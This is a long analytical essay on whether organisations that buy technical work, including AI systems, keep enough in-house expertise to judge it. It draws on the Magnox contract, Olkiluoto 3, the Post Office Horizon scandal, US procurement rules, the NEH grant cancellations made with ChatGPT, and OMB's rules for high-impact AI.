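UKAEA held Dounreay's site licence itself. The Magnox sites were ten old power stations that had closed or were about to close. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), a public body set up in 2005, owned them, but a separate company held the licences and employed the workforce. The NDA hired a private consortium to own that company temporarily and supply its senior managers. ONR's intelligent customer guidance therefore applied to the licensed company, not to the NDA, which wrote the contract and paid for the work.

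In 2012 the NDA invited bids to run these ten sites and two research sites under a contract worth up to £6.2 billion. Cavendish Fluor Partnership won and took over in September 2014 for a planned 14 years. The consortium's pay depended on how well it kept to an agreed cost for a defined amount of work. To define the work, the NDA had to predict 18 months in advance what condition each site would be in when the contract began.

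The prediction was badly wrong. The government's Holliday Inquiry (2021), led by Steve Holliday, a former head of National Grid, found that the NDA knew work was slipping at some key sites during the competition. Holliday saw no evidence that anyone there had considered what this meant for the prediction. The team running the competition did not think the risk was its responsibility, and nobody else seems to have taken it on.

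The NDA had planned to settle any differences with the winning bidder after the contract started. But the expected cost rose from £3.8 billion in its bid to £6.0 billion by early 2017. Changing the contract by that much risked breaking procurement law, because other firms had bid for a much smaller job. In March 2017 the government announced that the NDA would end the contract nine years early.

The NDA had also scored the bids wrongly. Its evaluators had to give more than 2,800 scores across four bids, using at least 20 different methods, and failing one "threshold" requirement could disqualify a bid. In July 2016 the High Court found that the NDA had changed scores in ways that kept the eventual winner in the competition, although it did not find bad faith. According to the National Audit Office's *The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's Magnox contract*, the NDA paid £97.3 million to settle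 the resulting claims. It also spent £13.8 million on advisers and an estimated £10.8 million on its own staff's time, for a total of about £122 million, most of which was due to the badly run competition rather than to misjudging the condition of the sites.

The Holliday Inquiry traced both failures partly to missing expertise. Several people with experience of large procurements had left before the competition. The NDA expected this to be its last such competition, so it decided not to invest much in replacing their skills. The core team had seven members and no dedicated finance expert, and its leader had never run a competition. Once the contract began, the NDA had fewer than 20 people to oversee companies with more than 3,500 staff.

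Holliday called the NDA a world leader in the technical side of decommissioning, but said that this did not make it a competent buyer. The NDA also had commercial specialists elsewhere in the organisation, but did not ask them to play an active enough part. Counting the NDA's experts would not have revealed this problem, much as counting the Coast Guard's engineers would not have revealed the one on Deepwater.

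The Holliday inquiry's account of the NDA suggests that documents can be a poor guide to an organisation's capability. The NDA had a tested procurement method, a risk register, outside advisers, several governing boards and repeated independent reviews. Holliday found that this "outwardly impressive process" gave people misplaced confidence. Teams of three or four people carried out the main government reviews in three to five days, and the NDA's board often saw only the resulting red, amber or green rating. An outside review had warned the NDA in 2007, with advice that closely resembled some of Holliday's own.

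The NDA did better at ending the contract. The National Audit Office's *Progress report* (2020) found that the NDA had negotiated a reasonable settlement in six months and avoided further litigation, although leaving early cost about £20 million. The consortium completed 93 percent, by value, of the work in the revised contract. But of 97 targets for the condition of the sites at the end of the contract, it fully met only 45 and partly met another 25.

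The NDA also recruited a commercial director and a director for nuclear operations. Its contract management team grew from 18 people in June 2018 to 18 staff and 16 consultants by January 2019. The NDA still struggled to keep up with the consortium's requests for changes, and it moved three people away from extra site monitoring for six months to help.

In one dispute, the larger team challenged its contractor over asbestos removal. NDA officials delayed approving two milestones, worth about £3 million, because they doubted the quality of the evidence that the consortium had removed the asbestos properly. They approved the work in December 2019 after deciding that the contract required only bulk removal and that the consortium had the right certificates. The specification limited how far they could act on their doubts.

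In September 2019 the NDA took direct ownership of the licensed company. Two months earlier it had estimated that making the sites safe for long-term storage would cost between £6.9 billion and £8.7 billion. Most of the increase since 2014 probably came from work that the sites needed whoever managed them, rather than from money wasted by the failed contract. The NDA had not known how much work there was. The National Audit Office thought it was too early to tell whether direct ownership would improve the NDA's knowledge of the work needed.

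### Olkiluoto 3

ONR also says that decisions about contractors contributed directly to problems at the Olkiluoto reactor project in Finland and the Flamanville reactor project in France, to the Buncefield oil depot explosion of 2005 and to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig explosion of 2010. Olkiluoto 3 is a useful test of that claim because the Finnish regulator, STUK, investigated it early and the regulator's head later discussed the causes in public.

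The licensee, TVO, already ran two reactors well on the same site, but nobody had completed a new one in Finland for about thirty years. In December 2003 it signed a turnkey contract, under which the French and German firms Areva and Siemens would deliver a finished plant. Laaksonen (2011), then STUK's director general, said in *Lessons for the next NPP projects* that a licensee needs detailed oversight of construction whatever the type of contract, because it will be responsible for safety once the plant operates.

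Problems began almost immediately, when workers pouring the reactor's concrete base changed the mix as they went. TVO did not tell STUK until about six months later. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the concrete still met the required standards, but that checking this stopped work for eight weeks. STUK's investigators found that Areva had often accepted the lowest bids, which tended to come from firms new to nuclear construction, and had not supervised those firms closely enough to make up for their inexperience.

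A more subtle error involved the emergency diesel generators. The plant had two different sets so that one fault would not disable both. But suppliers in separate chains bought identical air coolers from the same manufacturer, so extreme cold could have stopped every generator at once. Each cooler might have passed inspection. To catch the mistake, somebody had to know why the two sets were supposed to differ and compare what the different firms had bought.

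Laaksonen named one clear gap in TVO's own capability, which was a shortage of people who could review the design of digital control systems. The vendor also had too few people who could design them, and experienced engineers were scarce across the field. More generally, he said, consultants often did the oversight that vendors and licensees should have done with their own staff. But he attributed the delay mainly to an overambitious schedule, a design that was incomplete when construction began, and general inexperience in managing such a large project. More reviewers at TVO would have helped with some of this, but they could not have finished the vendor's design.

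Expert oversight also failed outright at least once. A manufacturer had to recast four of the five large forgings for the pressuriser, which keeps the reactor's cooling water from boiling, because a propeller in a cooling pond had not been working. TVO, Areva and STUK had all surveyed the factory without noticing the problem.

*Managing Safety In Subcontractor Networks*, by Oedewald and Reiman, two safety researchers who took part in STUK's inquiries, describes how the project hired more quality inspectors and simply found more faults. The quality database soon became overloaded, and nobody was analysing it for patterns. About 2,000 companies worked on the plant, and some foremen could not explain how their own work affected nuclear safety. They had agreed to tell their managers about any safety problem, but they might not have recognised one.

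On this view, an intelligent customer at the top of the contracting chain is not enough, because it learns about the work from people who may not know what matters. This is a fair criticism of oversight that consists mostly of inspection, but it applies less to ONR's guidance, which also expects a licensee to make sure that contractors' staff understand how their work affects safety. Still, a licensee can assess its own engineers far more easily than the understanding of welders employed by a subcontractor's subcontractor.

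Olkiluoto 3 was supposed to enter commercial operation in May 2009. It began regular production in April 2023.

### Departments that buy technology

TVO and UKAEA each had a regulator that could stop their work, but a UK government department that buys software does not. The National Audit Office can investigate, and the Public Accounts Committee, made up of MPs who examine public spending, can question senior officials and make recommendations. Neither can suspend a contract on the grounds that the department does not understand what it is buying.

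The government's assessment suggests that many departments would struggle to pass an inspection like ONR's. In its *State of digital government review* of January 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that the public sector spent about £26 billion a year on digital technology and data, more than half of it on outside suppliers. It found that technical architects, who decide how the parts of a system fit together, earned roughly a third less in the civil service than in private companies, and that contractors cost about three times as much as permanent staff.

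In March 2025, the Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* that around half of the digital and data roles the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. In an earlier National Audit Office survey, 70 percent of government bodies described skills as a barrier to using AI. The committee was also concerned that a few large suppliers might come to dominate the market, which would make a poor supplier harder to replace.

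These figures measure how hard it is to hire people, not how well departments judge their suppliers. A department with many vacancies might still have two excellent engineers on its most important contract. *Government's approach to technology suppliers*, published by the National Audit Office in January 2025, came closer to assessing that judgment. It found too few people with both commercial and technical skills, and criticised departments for not making enough use of their digital specialists when planning contracts. As with the NDA, some of the necessary knowledge existed within the organisation but was missing when officials wrote the specification.

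Unlike a nuclear licensee, a department can leave a technical post vacant and hire a contractor to do the work without having to decide who will check it.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The most serious British case of a public organisation failing to question its supplier's software is the Post Office's use of Horizon. Fujitsu supplied the system, which kept the accounts of Post Office branches from 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches and had to cover any money missing from their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally assumed that the sub-postmaster had made a mistake or stolen the money. Courts convicted more than 900 people on the basis of Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

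In December 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could create false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, something the Post Office had long denied. In 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash hundreds of the convictions.

To be an intelligent customer, the Post Office would have needed someone who could examine a disputed account and work out whether the software could have caused the shortfall. It relied heavily on Fujitsu, the software's supplier, to answer that question. In some prosecutions it used evidence from a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, to show that the system was reliable, so the supplier was in effect helping to judge its own product in cases where a person could go to prison. In July 2013 one of the Post Office's lawyers advised that Jenkins had failed to disclose faults he knew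 about.

But a shortage of expertise explains only part of what happened. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or at least should have known that the original version of Horizon could produce errors. Yet the Post Office maintained that the data were always accurate. The inquiry also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a result.

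Horizon only partly supports the case for more in-house engineers, because the Post Office already knew about some of the defects. Second Sight, the independent investigators it had brought in, reported in 2013 that the Post Office had told them of defects affecting 76 branches. More engineers might have found more defects sooner, but managers who would not act on the faults they already knew about might have ignored those too. The Post Office also needed managers willing to hear that their main system was wrong. Holliday found a milder version of this problem at the NDA, a reluctance to entertain bad news.

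### How much the cases prove

These cases are well documented because they went wrong. Governments don't set up public inquiries into contracts that finish on time, even if the customer never understood the work. There may be many such contracts, and some well-staffed customers may have had projects fail for other reasons. Without knowing how common either is, we can't estimate from these cases how much a lack of in-house expertise raises the risk of failure.

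They are better evidence of how such failures happen, because the investigators had access to documents and witnesses and could sometimes follow a mistake from one step to the next. The Magnox case is the most convincing. The NDA had information that its prediction was going out of date, but nobody connected the two, and the resulting gap helped to end the contract. Even there, Holliday would not say what the NDA would have done if it had discovered the errors in time.

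There is little evidence that the UK's nuclear rule, Licence Condition 36, improves outcomes. Regulators have used their powers to change what licensees do, as when they told British Energy to stop its staff cuts. But Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure* dates that demand to January 2000, before the condition's main provisions took effect, so the case shows the value of giving inspectors some authority more than the value of the condition itself. Nobody can know what would have happened if the company had gone ahead with the cuts.

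A green inspection rating, which rests on a sample, is even weaker evidence. Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that their absence is little evidence that any single rule works, particularly at plants with many other safeguards. No published study appears to compare similar organisations with and without an intelligent customer requirement. Such a study would be difficult in the UK because the regulator added the condition to every site licence at once, leaving no licensees without it for comparison.

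### What better evidence would look like

A regulator could test capability directly by planting several errors in a copy of a contractor's real analysis and asking the licensee's reviewers to assess it in the time they would normally have. The errors could include a wrong number, a missing option, or an assumption that does not fit the plant. If organisations with stronger in-house teams consistently found more of the serious errors, that would support the central assumption behind the rule. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably try harder than usual, so the results would show what they can do, but not necessarily what they do in routine work.

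Results are easier to compare for government departments than for nuclear plants, because departments sign many contracts and fail more often. Researchers could choose a large sample of software contracts before anyone knew how they would turn out. For each one, they would record who wrote the specification, who could evaluate the supplier's work, and whether those people had the time and authority to reject it. Some years later, they could compare cost increases, faults found after the department accepted the system, and the cost of changing supplier.

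The comparison would have to account for how difficult each project is. Departments tend to put their best people on their hardest projects, which are also the most likely to fail, so a simple comparison might suggest that expertise makes projects worse. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing departments that buy similar systems, or by studying cases where a hiring freeze removes specialists from some projects but not from others like them.

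## Whether the US rules apply when the contractor supplies AI

Federal agencies may not contract out inherently governmental functions. If an employee adopts the output of a vendor's AI model as her decision, she has formally performed the function herself, and the vendor has only sold her agency software. But all the reasoning may have come from the software, in which case she has exercised no more judgment than an official who signs a consultant's memo she cannot understand.

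Agencies face this question increasingly often. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, which cites GAO, federal uses of AI doubled between 2023 and 2024, and uses of generative AI increased ninefold. More than half of the agencies GAO selected for study mainly bought their generative AI instead of building it. The growth figures count uses, so a tool that transcribes meetings counts the same as one that ranks applicants for a benefit. They don't measure how many decisions AI influences, or how strongly.

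### Who performs the work?

A vendor's AI can influence an official decision in at least three ways. A contractor's staff may use it to write a report for the agency. The agency may run it inside its own process, for example to score applications. Or an agency employee may ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT a question.

The broadest argument for applying the rule starts from the FAIR Act, which defines an inherently governmental function as one that requires "performance by Federal Government employees". If a model chooses between two courses of action and the employee merely passes on the choice, no federal employee has exercised the discretion that makes the function governmental. On this reading, the rule would apply whether a vendor or the agency itself had built the model.

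A narrower argument relies on the pre-emption clause in Policy Letter 11-01 and on the letter's requirement that final agency action reflect officials' independent conclusions "and not those of contractors". The Office of Federal Procurement Policy explained this requirement by noting that contractors may have motives other than the public interest and may not be subject to the controls that apply to employees. Both concerns apply to the people who train a vendor's model.

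On the other hand, the ban concerns contracts and the work that contractors do under them. A company that sells an agency a spreadsheet program does not prepare the agency's budget. The FAIR Act also normally excludes advice and recommendations from its definition of an inherently governmental function, and an employee who can reject a model's recommendation still makes the final decision.

The employee's signature is the weakest of these points. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy has rejected "rubber stamp" approval of a contractor's draft, and its reasons do not depend on how the contractor produced the draft. The exclusion for advice is also limited, because the pre-emption clause is meant to cover advice that leaves an official with nothing to decide.

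The comparison with a spreadsheet is harder to answer, though it is imperfect. An official who types a formula has decided how to combine the numbers, but one who asks a language model to rank ten applicants may not have decided what makes one applicant better than another. The vendor's engineers have not decided that either, and they have never seen the applicants. The rule assumes that either an employee or a contractor exercises the discretion, and in this case it is difficult to say that either has.

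### Buying a product instead of a service

Policy Letter 11-01 covers products as well as services. In its comments on the letter, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy described contractors as entities providing "a product or service" to an agency under a procurement contract. A vendor that sells software is therefore a contractor in the letter's sense.

However, most of the letter's procedures, including the confirmation in the contract file and the yearly inventories, apply only to services. An agency that buys a software licence as a product may never have to ask whether the software will do work that the law reserves for federal employees. The FAR Council's proposal to move the rule into the part on service contracts could make this omission more likely. Many AI vendors sell subscriptions to models that run on the vendors' own computers. These subscriptions have features of both a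 product and a service, so two contracting officers could reasonably classify the same purchase differently.

Even an agency that did ask the question would struggle to answer it for a general chatbot. The letter tells officials to classify a function before they contract it out, but a chatbot has no particular function when the agency buys it. One employee may use it to tidy up an email and another to decide who gets a grant. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, notes in *Abdicated Judgment* that the government's largest civilian buying agency has signed organisation-wide agreements with leading AI firms at below-market prices. Tillipman is mainly worried about the standard commercial terms in these agreements. But the official who signs one also cannot know which decisions the software will influence, and the employee who later uses it for a decision has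 no contract to review.

An agency could sensibly work around the gap by asking whether the work would be closely associated with an inherently governmental function if a consultancy's staff had produced the same output. If so, the agency could apply the safeguards in Appendix C, however the purchase is labelled. The letter doesn't forbid this or clearly require it.

### When a contractor's staff use AI

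The case for applying the rule is strongest when the contractor's own staff use AI. A consultancy that has promised an agency an options paper is responsible for that paper whether its analysts wrote it or edited a model's draft. Work that was closely associated with an inherently governmental function remains so when the staff use AI to do it.

The agency may not know that its contractor has started using AI, though. Under Policy Letter 11-01, contractors may decide "what techniques and procedures to employ" unless the contract specifies them. In the portable-heater example, the consultancy could replace its engineers' analysis with a language model's without breaking the letter's rules. An official who then questioned an assumption in the options paper might find that nobody at the consultancy had chosen it.

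Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, provides a large example. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year trial in six states. Private technology firms use AI to help review requests for prior authorisation, which establishes before a treatment whether Medicare will pay for it. The trial covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or abuse, such as skin substitutes and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails to meet Medicare's rules, but the firm provides that clinician, and CMS pays the firm a share of the savings from its reviews.

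Deciding whether Medicare will pay for someone's operation looks like a judgment about an entitlement, which the FAIR Act's definition covers. But Medicare's coverage rules limit what a reviewer may decide, and doctors can resubmit a request or appeal if Medicare denies the claim. Congress has also long allowed private contractors to process and decide Medicare claims. CMS recruited the WISeR firms by inviting applications to join a payment model rather than through an ordinary purchase. If their agreements are not procurement contracts, Policy Letter 11-01 may not cover them.

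None of these arguments depends on AI. If a firm's nurses may lawfully review requests by hand, they can probably do so with software. If they may not, a clinician's approval does not solve the problem, because the clinician is not a federal employee either.

AI matters more for oversight. A clinician with hundreds of requests to clear might start accepting the model's suggested refusals, and the firm would have little financial reason to discourage her. CMS could check for this by having its own clinicians review a sample of refusals without seeing the model's output, but it would need to employ enough clinicians to do so.

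### When an agency runs a vendor's AI

The arguments are more evenly balanced when an agency runs the AI itself. Whether the rules apply then depends largely on how far the vendor has adapted the system to a particular decision.

In 2016, according to The Regulatory Review, a health department in Arkansas hired a software company to build an algorithm to assess disabled patients' needs. The algorithm reduced one amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". The federal rules do not bind a state, but a federal agency that bought a similar system would be buying a method of deciding who gets care. If the vendor chooses which questions count and how much each one matters, it is making choices much like those in drafting a policy, and the agency's staff apply them every time they run the software. The pre-emption clause seems to fit this case well, even if the agency bought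 the system as a product.

It fits less well if the vendor supplies only a general model and the agency works out how to use it. SweetREX is an example. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* describes it as an AI tool that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative, used to find regulations to repeal. An undergraduate economics student created SweetREX, which ran mainly on Google's Gemini model. DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of regulations at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The tool also reportedly wrote all of the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders.

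The Center, which campaigns for stronger regulation and is relying on other people's reporting, says employees could disagree with SweetREX's recommendations but had to justify any disagreement in writing. If that is right, employees could agree with almost no effort but had to work to disagree. The agency would also have had written reasons for the recommendations employees rejected, but not necessarily for those they accepted, which were the ones that could change the law.

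If a consulting firm had made a thousand recommendations on the same terms, the pre-emption clause would very likely have applied, because employees who must accept a contractor's answer unless they can refute it are not reaching independent conclusions. But the only obvious contractor in this case is Google, which sold a general model and, as far as the Center's account shows, had no part in deciding which housing rules to cut, so it is a stretch to say that Google pre-empted HUD's decision. The rule therefore seems to apply better to a carefully supervised system that a vendor has tailored to one decision than to SweetREX, even though SweetREX gave employees much less room for judgment.

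### When AI evaluates bids

Existing law most clearly requires an official to think for herself when she chooses a contractor. Tillipman imagines an understaffed official with a tight deadline whose AI tool reads the bids, rates them, writes up their strengths and weaknesses, and recommends a winner. The official reads the tool's fifty-page report, finds no apparent errors, and adopts it as her decision.

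Policy Letter 11-01 lets a contractor prepare the technical evaluation only if officials have the time and knowledge to judge it independently, and the official Tillipman describes lacks both. If the tool's report counts as the vendor's work, the agency has used it in a way the letter does not allow.

The agency has a problem even if the report does not count. The FAR provision that Tillipman quotes allows the official to use other people's analyses but requires the decision to represent her "independent judgment", with documented reasons for any tradeoffs. This applies no matter who prepared the analysis or whether the agency bought a product or a service. An official should check whether the rewritten FAR keeps this wording.

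Courts have said that the requirement means an official must do more than "parrot back" the strengths and weaknesses of the bids. She may adopt an evaluation team's findings without repeating all of its work, but she must add an independent rationale. Losing bidders have a strong incentive to enforce this. They have standing to challenge the award and can often afford lawyers, and the agency has to defend a written record. No comparable party checks an agency's decision about whether it has followed the pre-emption clause.

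Tillipman accepts that officials have always relied on evaluation teams whose reasoning they could not fully reconstruct, and that the law does not require an agency to disclose every mental step. But an official can ask a human evaluator why he marked a bid down and send him back to reconsider. With a proprietary AI system, she may have neither the contractual right nor the technical ability to find out how it applied the criteria. She can prompt a language model to explain its answer, but as The Regulatory Review points out, the reasons in that explanation may not be the ones that produced the answer.

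Tillipman therefore proposes that a tool's outputs should:

- give reasons that a person can read;
- follow the evaluation criteria that the agency announced to bidders;
- link each conclusion to something in the bid;
- allow evaluators to question, revise or reject them, beyond cosmetic editing.

The third condition is probably the most useful. An evaluator who can see which page of a bid led to a low rating can read that page and disagree with the rating. However, the conditions cannot ensure that she does so. Tillipman's example is also hypothetical, so no court has yet ruled on the official's decision in it.

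### When an employee consults a chatbot

The case against applying the rule is strongest when a federal employee asks a general chatbot for help with a decision. The agency has not contracted out any particular task, and the chatbot's vendor does not know about the decision. The employee is using the chatbot much as she might use a reference book, which Policy Letter 11-01 barely addresses.

A May 2026 court ruling shows how much damage can occur even when the procurement rule does not apply. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a federal judge in New York (McMahon, 2026) examined the largest mass cancellation of grants in the history of the endowment, which funds scholarship. In early April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Two young DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the process.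 Both were political appointees at another agency, so no contractor was involved in choosing the grants.

The endowment's own staff had rated its grants for their connection to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and related subjects that the new administration opposed. Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated as unconnected. He pasted in each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and give an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters total. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT would interpret it.

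The answers were often absurd. ChatGPT labelled a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes as DEI, with an explanation that only summarised the project and added "#DEI". It also flagged a whaling museum that wanted its new pavilion to be "inclusive". Neither man read the grant applications. Fox put ChatGPT's answers into the lists of grants to cancel, and neither he nor the government could identify any grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

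By law, the endowment's chair had authority over the grants. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, was not told about ChatGPT and later testified that he did not think AI was appropriate for this purpose. He asked Fox to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then drafted the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside the endowment.

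McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. McDonald claimed to have been the "final decider", but he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. McMahon found that he had not exercised meaningful authority and called his signature a "fig leaf". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, she permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations.

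This supports the view that a signature does not establish who made a decision. But the ruling concerned one group of officials displacing another. If McDonald had typed the same prompts and adopted the same answers himself, DOGE's lack of authority would not have been an issue. The constitutional problems would have remained, because they arose from the criterion for choosing grants, regardless of who applied it.

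The ruling's treatment of ChatGPT supports the other side of the argument. The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", because DOGE had selected it, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) concludes from the ruling that language models are tools, and that agencies go wrong when they treat one as a decision-maker with its own expertise. Ascher, a lawyer at the legal group Governing for Impact, would limit agencies to uses in which accountable officials can meaningfully check the output.

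Treating ChatGPT as an instrument stops officials from blaming it for what they do. It also makes the procurement rule harder to apply, because if a model's output is the government's own act, no contractor has performed the function. The best answer is probably to separate legal responsibility from effective judgment. For example, the pre-emption clause still applies to a consultancy that writes a regulation, even though the government is legally responsible for that regulation.

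The case also suggests that how an employee uses a chatbot matters more than what kind of product it is. Fox asked ChatGPT one standard question about grant after grant and copied the answers into a spreadsheet column, which is close to running a vendor's AI inside an agency process. An agency that worries only about specially purchased systems would miss this kind of use, since anyone with a chatbot and a spreadsheet can set it up in an afternoon.

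A separate appeal in the case does not concern ChatGPT. McMahon had earlier dismissed claims about closures and staff cuts at the endowment, and the scholars' organisations appealed against that dismissal in August 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The ACLS, one of those organisations, gave 29 May 2026 as the date for oral argument in its statement *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026). The May ruling is a trial court's decision, so it does not bind other courts, but its detailed findings about how officials used AI may well influence them.

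### The duty to give reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how federal agencies make decisions, lets courts set aside actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court required agencies to show a rational connection between the facts they found and the choice they made. An agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignore an important aspect of the problem. These duties apply to the agency's decision whoever supplied the analysis, so they apply whether AI is considered a contractor or a tool.

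The Regulatory Review's article, by an intern at the Center for Progressive Reform, argues that AI may make these duties impossible to meet. Nobody can say exactly which factors influenced a model's output, and a model trained on social media may have absorbed racist claims. If an agency relies on output based on an improper factor, the agency has relied on that factor too. Courts can't know exactly what officials considered either, and usually examine the agency's procedures instead. But the author thinks courts should be less forgiving of AI, because human imperfection is unavoidable while an agency can choose not to use a model. Officials, unlike models, also swear oaths and have legal protection if they report wrongdoing.

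This argument goes too far if it means that any use of a model taints a decision. Suppose a model recommends rejecting an application for a bad reason, and an official then reads the application and rejects it for a good reason of her own. The decision rests on her reason. The argument is much stronger when she has no reason apart from the model's recommendation, but it is hard to tell the two cases apart.

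A written explanation may not help much, because language models are good at writing them. Tillipman warns that an agency could end up with an impressive record full of tables and ratings that nobody in the agency can defend. A judge who reads only that record might take it for careful human analysis. Under the Act, courts are therefore better at noticing when an AI's reasons are bad than when officials have adopted good reasons without understanding them.

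Judges also depend on the agency to give them the right documents. In the humanities case, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned generative AI. McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including material on DOGE's use of ChatGPT. Most people who receive an unfavourable decision from an agency will not have the money or the lawyers to obtain such an order.

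### OMB's rules for high-impact AI

The most direct federal rules on the subject are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum usually cited as M-25-21. Vought (2025) issued it as director of OMB on 3 April 2025. Most of the memorandum is about adopting AI faster, but it also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety, or access to housing, credit and government services.

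M-25-21 closes two of the gaps in the procurement rule. It covers AI that an agency develops, buys or uses, and AI that others use on the agency's behalf, so it applies whether the agency bought a product or a service. A use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency cannot avoid the requirements for high-impact AI by having an employee sign off.

For each high-impact use, the agency must:

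- test the AI before deployment, if necessary by sending it queries and studying the results when the vendor will not disclose how it works;
- assess its likely effects, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it;
- monitor its performance;
- train the people who use it to interpret its output and act on it;
- provide human oversight "suitable" for the use;
- give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
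- take account of feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had a year to put these practices in place, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. The oversight requirement is vaguer than the one in Policy Letter 11-01, which calls for enough trained employees to make "independent and informed evaluations" of a contractor's work. An agency could argue that a quick check by a trained operator is suitable oversight, even if the operator would not know how to reach the decision without the AI.

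The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The list mostly concerns physical safety and decisions about individuals, so it covers some of the cases above much better than others.

| Use of AI | Is it on the list? |
|---|---|
| Reviewing treatments for WISeR | Yes, as the allocation of care in public insurance |
| Choosing regulations to repeal with SweetREX | No category names rulemaking |
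| Evaluating bids | No category names the choice of a contractor |
| Screening humanities grants | Not by name, though one category covers requests for "critical" federal benefits |

A use that is not on the list can still meet the general definition. Repealing a housing rule, for example, could affect many more people's access to housing than any single decision about a tenant. But the agency has to recognise for itself that an unlisted use meets the definition, whereas a listed use is presumed to meet it unless an official explains in writing why it does not.

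The words "principal basis" are also open to argument. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as only an "intermediary step", and another agency could say the same to avoid the requirements. A reviewer could test the claim by asking what else the officials read, how often they departed from the AI's answer, and why. Agreement alone is weak evidence that they relied on the AI, because the AI may have been right. In the humanities case, the officials had read only the short descriptions they gave to ChatGPT, so it is hard to see what other basis they could have had for the grants ChatGPT added.

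Agencies can also lawfully avoid some or all of the practices. A pilot programme is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency follows the practices where practicable. A trial planned for six years and six states, like WISeR, probably would not count as limited. Elements of the intelligence community do not have to follow the practices, and the memorandum does not cover AI used as a component of national security systems.

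For other uses, the chief AI officer can waive one or more of the requirements after finding in writing that following them would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. These rules do constrain the officer, but the same officer is also responsible for promoting AI across the agency, and nobody outside the agency has to approve the waivers. Like Policy Letter 11-01, Vought's memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person who thinks an agency has wrongly waived human oversight cannot sue on that ground alone.

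## Whether officials can judge what an AI system produces

Policy Letter 11-01 and ONR's guidance on contractors both assume that someone on the customer's side can tell good work from bad. When a consultancy writes a report, that person can ask its engineers why they chose a particular figure. A vendor usually cannot explain why its AI model produced a particular output, and may replace the model before anyone asks.

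### What the customer has to know

In the waste-store example, somebody at the contractor had chosen the assumption about the air vents and could defend or change it. Machine-learning software instead derives its behaviour from examples. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study the safety consultancy wrote for ONR, explains why this makes the customer's job harder.

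Conventional software starts from a specification of what it should do with each input. Developers tend to use machine learning for tasks that nobody can specify in that much detail, such as recognising a person in a photograph. The training examples then serve as the specification, and they may not match what the customer thought it was asking for. In some cases nobody can say for certain whether an output is an error.

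Errors are also hard to correct. Changing a model to remove one error can affect how it handles every other input, whereas a consultant who fixes a wrong figure in one chapter does not usually introduce mistakes into the others. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict these effects for all but the simplest models, so a vendor's update can invalidate checks the customer has already made. Testing helps less than one might expect, because a model that is right about two similar cases can still be wrong about a third between them.

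The contrast with human contractors is easy to exaggerate, because experienced consultants also rely on hunches and can invent reasons for them afterwards. A customer can also test a model in ways no consultant would tolerate, such as submitting the same benefit application 200 times and changing only the age. That would show whether age affects the answer for that application, but not why, or whether it matters for other applicants.

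An official therefore probably needs to know more about her own cases than about the model's mathematics. She has to know what a right answer looks like, which cases differ from those used to test the model, and where a wrong answer would do the most harm. She also needs to know which version of the model is running. An agency may already employ people with most of this knowledge, unless it has let them go.

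### What nuclear regulators expect of licensees that use AI

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators set out joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They sort uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the system acts. A failure could be serious if AI helps to design a safety system, but people have time to verify the output before acting on it, which they may not have if AI controls a reactor. Most of the government uses discussed earlier are like the design tool, since an official choosing a contractor has days or weeks to check the output.

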